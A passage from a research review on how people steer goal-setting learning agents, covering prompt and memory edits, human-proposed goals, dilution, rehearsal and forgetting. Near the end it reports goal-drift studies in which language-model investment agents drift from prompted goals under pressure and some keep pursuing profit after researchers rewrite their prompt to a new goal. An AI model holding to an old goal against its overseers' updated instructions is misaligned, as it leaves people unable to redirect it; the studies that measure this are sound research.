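after rescaling the two terms in the brackets. The number α sets how much preparation counts. A separate estimate helped it choose among goals on which the agent had not yet succeeded.

For the kitchen robot, this could correct the sampler's preference for cups. Suppose the robot is improving by 0.1 at putting cups into bowls and by 0.02 at fetching water. Learning progress alone favours the cup task five to one. If the owner gives importance only to ice, and the language model correctly rates fetching water as useful for ice and the cup task as irrelevant, the cup task scores zero and the robot practises fetching water.

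The method helped most when the researchers assigned importance to only one goal. On some goals, the agent then made substantial progress where an agent guided by learning progress alone had achieved little or nothing. When all goals were equally important, the improvement was modest for an agent that could only choose basic actions and larger for one that could reuse whole skills it had learned. But the method doesn't account for harm that practice on one goal may do to another, so it wouldn't predict the inertia in the wall task.

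No person took part in these experiments, but the importance weights would give people a simple way to say what they want and leave the order of tasks to the program. This would suit people who know what they want from an agent but not how it learns.

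## Steering agents whose goals a language model writes

In the Craftax experiments, a language model rated goals from a fixed list. A model can also write the goals, which gives people a new way to steer the agent: editing the model's prompt, the ordinary text that contains its instructions and examples. A proposal to the block-stacking arm affects one episode and any later rehearsals, but an edit to the prompt can affect every goal the agent sets from then on.

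As with IMAGINE's descriptions, the external share q stays at zero even if a person's edit has changed every goal. The important questions are how far an edit changes the goals and whether the agent then learns anything different.

### How LMA3 writes and scores its goals

IMAGINE could invent goals only by swapping words in sentences its scripted partner had used. With LMA3, Colas replaced both the partner and the word-swapping with a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The agent acts in CookingWorld, a text-based kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. Each episode lasts 25 steps and begins in the same situation. At each step the agent chooses from roughly 30 to 50 actions, such as opening the fridge or picking up the knife.

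The language model does three jobs, each with its own prompt. An episode works as follows:

1. The *goal generator* reads a record of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already achieved. It writes a new goal and divides it into two to four subgoals from the list. To move the yellow apple and the yellow potato into the cupboard, for example, the agent should pick up each one and then put each one away.
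2. The agent replays the stored actions for each subgoal, sometimes cutting the last sequence short. It spends any remaining steps on random actions, favouring ones it has rarely tried.
3. The *relabeller* reads what happened and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, whatever it was aiming for.
4. The *reward function* checks the original goal, the subgoals and the relabeller's list against the record. This is partly to catch achievements that the relabeller has made up.
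5. For each confirmed goal, the agent stores the actions that led to it, unless it already has a shorter sequence.

The goal generator starts only after 4,000 of the 10,000 episodes. Until then, the agent picks at random from the goals the relabeller has described. The relabeller therefore supplies nearly all of the agent's early goals, and later the building blocks for the generator's goals, so editing the relabeller's prompt can affect the agent's goals throughout training.

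Colas kept the learning method simple to limit the cost of using the language model. Replaying stored actions works only because the kitchen is always the same, so the results are better evidence of which goals the agent collects than of how well a realistic agent would learn them.

The reward function also makes mistakes. On 100 human-labelled episodes, it missed 9% of successes and accepted 9% of failures. One alternative is to have the language model write the test for success as code. Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024) generated goals this way in *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, using estimates of how difficult and learnable the goals were. In preliminary experiments, a higher proportion of the goals were learnable than with an adapted earlier method. Their curriculum is automatic, but a person could in principle read such a program and correct the exact condition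 for success.

### Changing the examples in one prompt

The relabeller's prompt includes two short records of someone acting in a house, each followed by a list of goals that the person achieved. In the plain version, these are simple goals such as "roast a white onion" and "open the trash can". Colas tested the effect of replacing the 11 simple goals with 11 more elaborate ones, such as "open three containers" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it", while keeping the records the same. Colas calls this human advice, and the researchers provided it themselves.

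The edit differed slightly from this description. The printed prompt contains ten elaborate goals, not 11, and the reasoning before each list also changed. For instance, it now includes the claim that mentioning consecutive steps is an interesting way to describe goals. The test therefore measures the effect of the whole edit, not just the examples.

Colas measured the number of distinct goals and the variety of verbs at the start of their descriptions. If p_s is the share of goals that begin with verb s, the diversity of order k is

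diversity = (Σ p_s^k)^(1/(1 − k)).

With k = 0, this is the number of different verbs. As k approaches 1, it becomes the exponential of the entropy, which can be read as the effective number of equally common verbs. If half of an agent's goals begin with "cook", a quarter with "open" and a quarter with "take", the value is 3 at k = 0 and about 2.8 as k approaches 1. The second value is lower because "cook" is more common than the other verbs.

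Each version had five runs. LMA3 found around 9,000 distinct goals in 10,000 episodes, and the advice produced a significant and lasting increase in diversity. Switching on the goal generator increased it only slightly. With the advice, more of the goals combined several actions or objects, and slightly more used general words such as "ingredient" or "container". Colas shows the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

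This is good evidence that a few lines of text can influence thousands of goals, but weaker evidence that the agent behaved differently. An agent that opens a cupboard, a drawer and a bin has opened three containers, whether or not the relabeller describes it that way. The complexity measure counts words such as "and", "two" and "three", which appear in some of the new examples, so the relabeller could raise the score by copying the examples' style. The verb count has a similar problem, as Colas acknowledges, because it treats "grab" and "pick up" as different verbs.

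Colas also tested the agents on 69 goals that the researchers had written, mostly about picking up, cutting and cooking things. After an exact checker had searched the agents' stored actions for ones that achieved these goals, the average score was 98% with the advice and 99% without it. The advice didn't weaken the agents' basic skills, but the scores were too close to perfect to show any improvement. On the hardest goal, preparing and eating the meal in the cookbook, two of the five agents with the advice succeeded, compared with three of the five without it.

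The advice asked only for a different style of goal. Changing the subject, as someone who wants a tidy kitchen would need to do, may be harder. Nearly everything the goal generator produced was some kind of recipe, even though the two examples in its prompt are about washing dishes and lighting a fire. Colas attributes this to the environment, a kitchen full of food. A direct instruction to avoid cooking might have worked better than examples, but Colas didn't test one.

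### Which edits have an effect

Agents now often keep notes in text files between sessions, so people can edit their memory as well as their prompts. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of edit in *Is this machine playing?*, although nobody proposed goals to their agents. They gave a coding assistant a simulated body on an island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and told it only to begin. Thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours there. The island and the conversation reset every hour, but the agents' notes remained. The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew pictures with the cubes and invented their own versions of bowling and basketball.

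In experiments by Cloos and colleagues, a file in each agent's workspace described it as curious and easily bored. When they removed this file and most of the other added instructions in five more runs, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Changing the model seemed to matter more. Five agents based on GPT-5.5 and five based on Kimi K2.6 did a much narrower range of things, even when they were described as curious. These agents also ran in different software, which may explain part of the gap.

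Editing specific notes had clearer effects. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this and asked the agent to build towers, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other tasks didn't change. Another agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted its mistaken note that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them. Notes persist, which makes useful edits powerful but also means a mistaken note can affect an agent for a long time.

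The researchers assigned the goals in these tests, so the results show only that notes affect what an agent can do. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that notes also affect what an agent chooses to do. In 25 consecutive sessions, one agent read its list of figures it had already drawn and then picked one that wasn't on it, such as a butterfly or a sailboat. A person could probably have redirected the agent by adding to the list, but nobody tried.

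Even a direct instruction may change behaviour only some of the time. *AgentHabit* (2026) identified the rarest behaviour of two language models on each of 23 aspects of how they work, then told the models to adopt it. For the larger model, the average frequency of these behaviours rose from 3.6% to 23.0%. The behaviours were work habits, such as offering guidance on next steps, so it is unclear how well the result applies to goals.

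### Agents that also take goals from people

People can also temporarily take over from the language model. Cloos and colleagues describe Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, in which a language model normally chooses the tasks and the agent stores working code for later use. In one demonstration, people broke building projects into smaller steps and had the agent complete them one by one. This shows that a person can set the agent's goals without retraining it. But the evidence is anecdotal, because the demonstration didn't measure how often the agent succeeded with and without human plans, or test whether its own choices changed afterwards.

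#### A goal of its own after every request

The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* combines human and self-generated goals in every run. It uses Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and can read and write files. The user can first enter a request or feedback. The agent then writes its own task, carries it out with short programs and saves a summary to a file that it can read in later runs. If the user has made a request, the agent may refine, modify or replace it.

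This gives people less control than the coin flip, which guarantees that some episodes use human goals exactly as given. But a user can also comment on how the agent should choose goals, for example by asking for more novelty.

The results are all qualitative. The agent reliably followed detailed instructions but often failed when a request was vague. Left alone over many runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to check for prime or square numbers. The researchers note that such tasks are common in the model's training data. The agent also repeated tasks if it failed to record that it had finished them. Its tasks varied most when the researchers told it to save each one along with its actions and outcome.

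When users occasionally suggested more novel tasks, the agent adjusted reasonably well in the next run. But it didn't save the feedback, so the effect soon disappeared. This result doesn't show whether saving an instruction is enough to make it last.

#### Separate channels for different requests

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIvilization v0*, give people more structured ways to intervene. Their agents live in a simulated society where they study, work, manufacture goods and trade. The platform opened to the public in August 2025 and has had tens of thousands of agents, so the people steering them are real users. They have three channels:

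- A *long-term goal* enters the agent's long-term memory. It affects how the agent divides its plans into areas such as study and trade, and which tasks it puts first.
- A *temporary command*, such as an order to buy something or sleep, goes to a simpler planner that acts on it immediately. The agent records the result in short-term memory, and repeated commands may eventually change its habits.
- *Chat* doesn't trigger any action directly. The agent reflects on it, and this may change its diary and later its profile, a text describing its beliefs, values, personality, mood and habits.

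In all three cases, the agent must still follow the simulation's rules. For example, a user can't make it take a job for which it lacks the education.

Fan and colleagues tested the planner in controlled experiments with 80 agents per version. Given a narrow order to make computer chips, agents with the full planner made 6.14 on average, and agents whose planner didn't divide its plans into areas made 6.15. This supports using a simpler route for temporary commands. Given a vague instruction to try many different actions, agents with the full planner tried 66 on average, while those whose planner didn't break objectives into smaller ones tried only 42. Every agent had an assigned goal, so the experiments show how well agents pursue a person's goal but not how it changes their other choices.

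The public data come closer to measuring that influence. The researchers took 13,173 agents with at least eight versions of their profile, and compared periods when an agent received messages with periods when the same agent received none. They measured how much the profile's wording changed from one version to the next, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common):

| Messages since the last version | Extra change in profile |
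|---|---|
| Any | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0.0026 (not significant) |
| 2–3 | 0.0011 (not significant) |
| 4–7 | 0.0040 |
| 8 or more | 0.0084 |

The average change between versions was about 0.76, so eight or more messages were associated with only about 1% more change than usual. People might also write more during an eventful period for their agent, which would change its profile anyway. Fan and colleagues describe the result as an association and leave causal tests to later work.

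It is also unclear which channel has the most influence. Daily prompts, the channel for long-term direction, had a statistically significant effect, while commands and chat did not. But the estimated effect of chat was slightly larger than that of daily prompts, though less certain. None of these figures measure whether a profile changed in the direction the user wanted, or whether the agent then behaved differently.

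### Can a language model stand in for the person?

If a model can write goals in a person's place, people might not need to propose any. The practical case is strong. One LMA3 run cost about $240 at 2023 prices, which paid for roughly 30,000 requests to the language model. A person answering the same requests at ten seconds each would need 83 hours, and ten seconds is hardly enough to read a 25-step record and list ten achievements. A model also captures much common sense about what people do in kitchens. LMA3 was not given the 69 test goals, yet its agents found ways to achieve nearly all of them.

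Colas calls the language model a crude model of human interests. One can test how crude it is by giving people and language models the same free choice of goals and comparing what they choose.

#### A test with potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* compares 175 people with five language models, each run 50 times, on a game about brewing potions. The people had played the game in an earlier study. Each of the six potions requires two or four ingredients in a particular order. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so learning one can help with another.

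Participants first tried each potion twice. On each of the next 144 turns, they chose a potion, guessed its recipe and learned whether they were right. Finally, they took a test that covered every potion four times, along with two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. Nobody had told them about the test or offered them a reward for learning the recipes, so their choices mostly reflected what they wanted to learn.

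The last column of this table gives the effective number of potions each group chose among, calculated from the average entropy in the same way as the effective number of verbs for LMA3. The maximum is 6.

| | Success on chosen potions | Success in surprise test | Chose the same potion again | Effective number of potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 4.5 |
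| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 1.2 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 4.1 |

People tended to work through the potions until they had learned them and then practised them in rotation. GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one recipe that worked and kept using it. This gave them high scores during the free turns but low ones in the test, where knowing one of the six recipes gives a score of about 17%. Claude kept choosing the first potion on the list, usually without finding its recipe. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, switched between potions more than people did and learned little.

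Gemini was the exception. It learned every recipe, and it repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did. But it spread its choices less evenly than people did, and its runs varied less in performance than people did. Every model, including Gemini, differed more from its most similar person than people differed from each other.

Repeating the comparison with acrobatic moves instead of potions, or with nonsense words for names, made little difference overall, although Claude did better with the acrobatic moves. Newer models don't necessarily behave more like people. GPT-5.4, which played the same kind of online game as the human participants, repeated its previous choice 84% of the time, often when the recipe was wrong. In a separate fishing game that measures how long players stick with a goal after a better one appears, Gemini and Qwen3 were about as persistent as people,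 GPT-5 was more persistent, and Centaur gave up too early.

#### What this means for proposing goals

A model can be a useful partner without choosing like a typical person. The owner of a kitchen robot wants it to propose goals that lead to ice, and how university students would explore a potion game doesn't matter for that. The researchers note that matching human choices isn't always desirable.

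But some of these failures would be bad in any partner. If GPT-5 proposed goals the way it chose potions, the agent would practise one mastered skill repeatedly. LMA3 partly avoids this because its program supplies a varied list of known goals and its prompt includes an instruction to propose something "new, interesting, or creative". The potion prompt contains the rules and a question about which potion the model would like to make, but no instruction to learn or explore. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, its test score rose to 32%, but it repeated its previous choice even more often, in 98% of turns.

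The lack of variety between runs is harder to fix. Different people will propose different goals because they want different things, but 50 copies of one model may all suggest similar goals. Someone who replaces several human partners with a single model could therefore narrow what the agent learns without noticing.

The researchers also tried a simple way of steering with text, telling three of the models to act as a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit. GPT-5 still chose the same potion again 95% of the time. Gemini did so only 33% of the time, down from 53%, which made it less like the people it was supposed to imitate. The added text described who was choosing, not what they wanted, so these results don't show that text can't change how a model chooses goals. The study didn't test an instruction to learn as many recipes as possible, or to learn one particular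 recipe, which would be closer to what a robot's owner would write.

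## How long human influence lasts

An edited prompt goes on affecting a language model's goals for as long as the model reads and follows it. Most other kinds of help are single events. A partner proposes a tower or describes a red door, and the agent may then train for another 100,000 episodes. The influence of that help can last in four senses:

- The goal stays in the repertoire, so the agent could still choose it.
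- The agent keeps practising the goal.
- The agent keeps the skill, whether or not it still practises.
- The goal shapes other goals that the agent generates later.

Any of these can happen without the others. A kitchen robot that learned to make ice might still have ice on its list of goals but attempt it only once in 10,000 episodes. Or it might forget how to freeze water but still make tea every day, because it learned to fetch water while learning to make ice.

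The first sense is the easiest to satisfy, since these agents generally add goals to their repertoires and don't remove them. Satisfying it guarantees very little, though. A new word or goal tends to stay, but an increase in how often the agent practices a goal lasts only if something in the program maintains it.

### How a growing repertoire dilutes human goals

Suppose a person has added 20 goals and the agent samples its whole repertoire uniformly. The human goals' share of practice is 20 divided by the size of the repertoire, so it shrinks with every discovery:

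| Goals in the repertoire | Share of practice for the 20 human goals | Attempts at each one per 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 100 |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 25 |
| 12,666 | 0.16% | 8 |

The last row is the number of arrangements on the wider map that Akakzia used for the five-block arm. The arm usually discovered between 4,000 and 6,000 arrangements, so the third row is closer to what would happen in practice.

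Dilution also concentrates human influence early in training. If the repertoire grows steadily from 100 goals to 12,666, the human goals get about 0.77% of practice over the whole run, and half of that comes in the first 8% of the episodes. This works for goals the agent can learn immediately. If a goal is still too hard at that stage, the agent makes most of its attempts at it before it is ready to learn it.

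Reserving a fixed share of episodes for human goals keeps them from losing practice as the agent discovers other goals. If the program sets aside 5% of episodes for the 20 human goals, each gets 0.25% of practice, or 250 attempts per 100,000 episodes. With 12,666 goals, that is about 32 times what uniform sampling would give it. Adding more human goals would still reduce the practice each one gets, and with 200 of them, each would get only a tenth as much.

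Memory needs similar protection. The ScienceWorld agent did better when rare goals got as much replay as common ones. Teodorescu and colleagues also tried choosing goals to replay by difficulty, but this made hardly any difference. The important thing seems to be giving every goal a reasonable share of replay.

### Rehearsing proposals when the partner is away

The five-block arm has a reserve of this kind. When it reaches a frontier goal but fails at the beyond goal that follows, the program saves the pair in a separate store. In each later self-directed episode, the arm has a 50% chance of rehearsing a stored pair instead of sampling from its ordinary repertoire. To rehearse, it picks a pair at random and aims for the frontier goal and then the beyond goal, as if the partner were there.

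Akakzia and colleagues tested the arm with and without rehearsal, running each version five times with a program as the partner. When 0.2% of episodes were social, the arm reached its best performance only with rehearsal. When 20% were social, it did so either way, but faster with rehearsal. The partner also ran out of frontier goals sooner in the 20% runs with rehearsal, after about 30% of training, and the arm then continued alone.

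The 0.2% result therefore depends on much more practice than the figure suggests. If q is the share of live proposals and s is the fraction of self-directed episodes in which the store contains something, the share of episodes that can pursue the partner's goals is

effective share = q + (1 − q) × 0.5 × s.

With q = 0.002 and a store that is never empty, the effective share is 0.501, or about half of all episodes. Even if the store were empty 80% of the time, the effective share would be about 10%, or 50 times the live share.

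If a run has 240,000 episodes and the partner proposes about 100 beyond goals, as estimated earlier, up to 120,000 episodes could go to rehearsal, or about 1,200 per pair if every proposal failed at first and stayed in the store. An arrangement the arm found by itself would get about 30 attempts from the other half of the self-directed episodes, assuming 4,000 known arrangements.

The live share still correctly measures how much work the partner does, but it greatly understates how much of the training follows the partner's suggestions. The maze agent with 1% social episodes couldn't reliably return to everything it had discovered, possibly because it didn't store failed proposals and so couldn't rehearse them. It was also a simpler agent, which may be another reason.

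#### Where to store a failed proposal

Akakzia later compared five ways of handling failed proposals, with the partner present in 7% to 9% of episodes:

| What the agent does after failing a beyond goal | Beyond goals the partner proposed | Arrangements the agent discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stores it separately and chooses its own stepping stone when rehearsing | 1,878 | 5,833 |
| Stores it separately with the partner's frontier goal | 1,280 | 4,306 |
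| Stores it separately and later aims for it directly | 1,113 | 4,298 |
| Adds it to the ordinary repertoire | 951 | 4,403 |
| Forgets it | 6,478 | 4,177 |

The fourth row is a direct test of dilution, because those agents kept every proposal but sampled each no more often than any other goal. They eventually did better than agents that forgot the proposals, but learned significantly more slowly than agents with a separate store that guaranteed practice on them.

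Forgetting made the partner propose three to seven times as many beyond goals. If the partner used the small map of 321 arrangements, as in most of Akakzia's experiments, it must have proposed each arrangement about 20 times on average, and a person would probably have given up before then.

Rehearsal is limited in how well it makes human influence last, because only failed proposals enter the store. If the arm achieves a beyond goal on its first try, the goal goes straight into the ordinary repertoire, where dilution begins. Rehearsal helps the agent learn a human goal but doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep practising it after succeeding. Someone who cares about long-term performance would want a second store for goals the agent has already mastered.

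### What happens to skills without practice

The effect of fading practice depends on how well the agent remembers. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained agents on a series of small grid-world tasks, such as unlocking a door or crossing a room. The agents acted in only one task at a time and couldn't go back to earlier ones. Each had a world model (a network that learns to predict what will happen) and a policy that learned from attempts the world model simulated.

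Without replay, training on a single new task destroyed most of the first skill. The average score on the first task fell from 0.96 to 0, 0.12 and 0.27 in three runs. Freezing the policy after the first task didn't help, because the rest of the network kept changing and the frozen policy no longer worked with the input it received.

Nijjer then gave the agents an unlimited memory of past experience and a series of four tasks. This preserved three of the skills but not the crossing task, which was the second of the four. The oldest skill survived almost perfectly, so age alone doesn't determine what an agent forgets. Two kinds of active rehearsal protected the crossing task much better:

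| Method | Final scores on the crossing task | Runs that kept all four skills |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of all past experience | 0.35, 0.51, 0.25 | 0 of 3 |
| Also copying real episodes that had gone well | 0.63, 0.68, 0.74 | 3 of 3 |
| Also copying the best imagined attempts | 0.87, 0.75, 0.83 | 3 of 3 |

In the last method, the agent paused after every 2,000 steps of the new task to rehearse the earlier ones. For each earlier task, it imagined attempts starting from remembered situations and trained its policy to copy the best quarter of them, repeating this 50 times. This let it keep its old skills without carrying out the old tasks again. With four tasks, rehearsal added about 15% to the computation. The extra computation grows with the number of tasks, so rehearsing 20 separate human goals this way might add around 75%.

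A skill that seems lost may also be quick to recover. In the agents that lost the crossing skill, the world model could still distinguish success from failure at the task as well as before. Nijjer froze the world model and trained the policy to copy its best imagined attempts. All three agents recovered the skill without new experience of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning on imagined attempts failed in all three cases.

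These results come from three runs per method in very simple environments. The agents also trained on one task at a time, whereas an autotelic agent mixes its goals and often practises similar ones. A block-stacking arm that stops building one particular tower still practises grasping and lifting, so it will probably forget much less than Nijjer's agents did. The skill needed for an unusual human goal is less protected because few other goals use it.

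#### What the memory keeps

An agent with limited memory has to choose between keeping old experience and keeping new experience. *Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling* (2025) explains the problem for agents that receive different goals in each episode. If a small memory always discards the oldest experience, the agent forgets how to reach goals from the first half of training. Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of all experience so far, but then the agent may not learn enough from the goals in the second half.

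Suppose a person proposes goals in 50 episodes at the start of a run of 250,000, and the memory holds 25,000 episodes. A memory that discards its oldest contents will have lost all 50 after about a tenth of the run. A reservoir will still have about five of them among its 25,000 episodes at the end. To preserve the human goals reliably, the program would have to store those 50 episodes separately, which would take only 0.2% of the memory.

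A sampler based on absolute learning progress also offers some protection, but only after it detects that the agent is forgetting a goal. If it chooses goals at random in 20% of episodes and the repertoire has 12,666 goals, it tests any given mastered goal about once every 63,000 episodes. MAGELLAN's predictions would help if performance on similar goals declined together.

### Human goals that lead to other goals

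A goal proposed by a human can lead the agent to new goals. Once the arm has built its first stack of four, it can discover a stack of five, which it would probably never have found alone. The original proposal still matters even if the arm never builds that stack of four again.

Human goals can offset dilution by leading the agent to new goals. If 20 human goals each lead to ten others that the agent would otherwise have missed, 220 goals in a repertoire of 1,000 come from the person. Under uniform sampling, those 220 get 22% of the practice, although the original 20 get only 2%. The experiments don't include a count like this, and it would be hard to make because the agent might have found some of the later goals without the human ones.

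The comparison of storage methods gives some indirect evidence. Agents that rehearsed the partner's pairs discovered about as many arrangements as agents that forgot them, while agents that chose their own stepping stones towards the partner's goals discovered 40% more. Akakzia suggests that choosing their own stepping stones made these agents less dependent on the partner's proposals and so encouraged wider exploration. Repeating a person's suggestions exactly may therefore preserve those goals without adding much variety, while giving the agent some freedom in how it reaches them could preserve the goals and add variety.

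### How well language models keep a goal

A language-model agent can keep a human goal in its prompt, where neither dilution nor retraining can remove it, but the agent may stop following the goal as the conversation gets longer. Two studies have measured this with a simulated investment fund. Researchers wrote a goal into the agent's prompt, either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, and then sent it news and messages that favoured the other goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of these messages for the first study, and the second study used slightly modified versions.

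Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by comparing each agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If the share of its budget going to suitable stocks fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly, and the best agent then followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). All the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more if they had first spent a long time on a temporary goal.

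Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They scored drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget,

so an agent with 70% of its money in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.3. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. For a person who states a goal clearly, this is good evidence that it can survive a fairly long run, even under pressure.

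#### Earlier behaviour can compete with the prompt

The models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the full record of a run by GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. Most models recovered in a similar test where the agent had to rank patients in a simulated emergency room.

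When an agent reads records of its past activities before setting a goal, those records can influence its choice alongside any new instruction. If it has spent 50 sessions drawing pictures, it may keep drawing even after a person asks it to build towers. The same applies when a newer model inherits an older one's notes.

A goal set by a person can last longer than the person wants. In another experiment, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though the version of Claude that reasoned first usually switched.

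Newer models have since replaced all of these. The agents also had only two goals to choose between, both assigned to them. Neither study tested relying on a memory file to keep a goal, which adds the risk that the agent might not save the goal or read it again. The small Qwen agent that wrote its own tasks lost its users' feedback this way after a single run.

### What happens after the partner leaves

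The most direct way to measure lasting influence is a withdrawal test, in which the partner leaves partway through training and researchers track the agent's goals afterwards. There seems to be no published withdrawal test of an autotelic agent, but a few experiments come close.

In *Value Internalization* (2024), agents learned navigation tasks with extra rewards from a simulated caregiver. When these rewards stopped, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent unlearned the behaviour. A second agent, which had learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and used the predictions in their place, did not. IMAGINE's learned reward function similarly let the agent keep learning after its partner had left. Both experiments measured how well the agents performed but did not track which goals they chose.

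Whenever the five-block arm's partner ran out of proposals, the effect was similar to a person withdrawing. With 20% social episodes, the arm trained alone for the last 70% of the run and still mastered the test classes. But the partner stopped only because every frontier was exhausted, and the arm might still have been rehearsing stored proposals. A person is more likely to leave because they are busy, before proposing many of the useful goals.

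A proper test could train four groups of agents with the same starting conditions:

1. The partner stays throughout.
2. The partner leaves halfway through.
3. The partner leaves halfway through and the researchers also erase the store of failed proposals.
4. There is never a partner.

Comparing the second and third groups would show how much of the influence depends on rehearsal. In each group, researchers would record how often the agent chose the partner's goals, how well it could still achieve them on request, and which new goals it discovered. At regular intervals after the partner left, they could also calculate D, the difference between the outcomes of self-directed episodes with and without a partner. To separate forgetting from permanent loss, they could count the episodes the agent needed to relearn a goal.

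Researchers interpreting the results would need to allow for dilution, the fall in each goal's share of practice as the repertoire grows. Suppose 5% of episodes are reserved for 20 human goals, and the rest are drawn evenly from a repertoire of 1,000 goals that includes those 20. While the partner is present, the agent practises the human goals in about 6.9% of episodes. If the reserve ends when the partner leaves, their share falls immediately to 2%, and then to 0.5% as the repertoire grows to 4,000. The agent is treating these goals like any others, so the decline doesn't mean it has rejected them. It would be more informative to compare them with goals of similar difficulty that the agent discovered itself at about the same time.

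The result would probably depend on whether the agent could have found the same goals alone. The simulated hand learned to turn an egg-shaped object almost as well without external goals, so any difference between the groups might soon disappear. The five-block arm never discovered tall stacks without a partner, so the difference should last at least as long as the arm can still build them.
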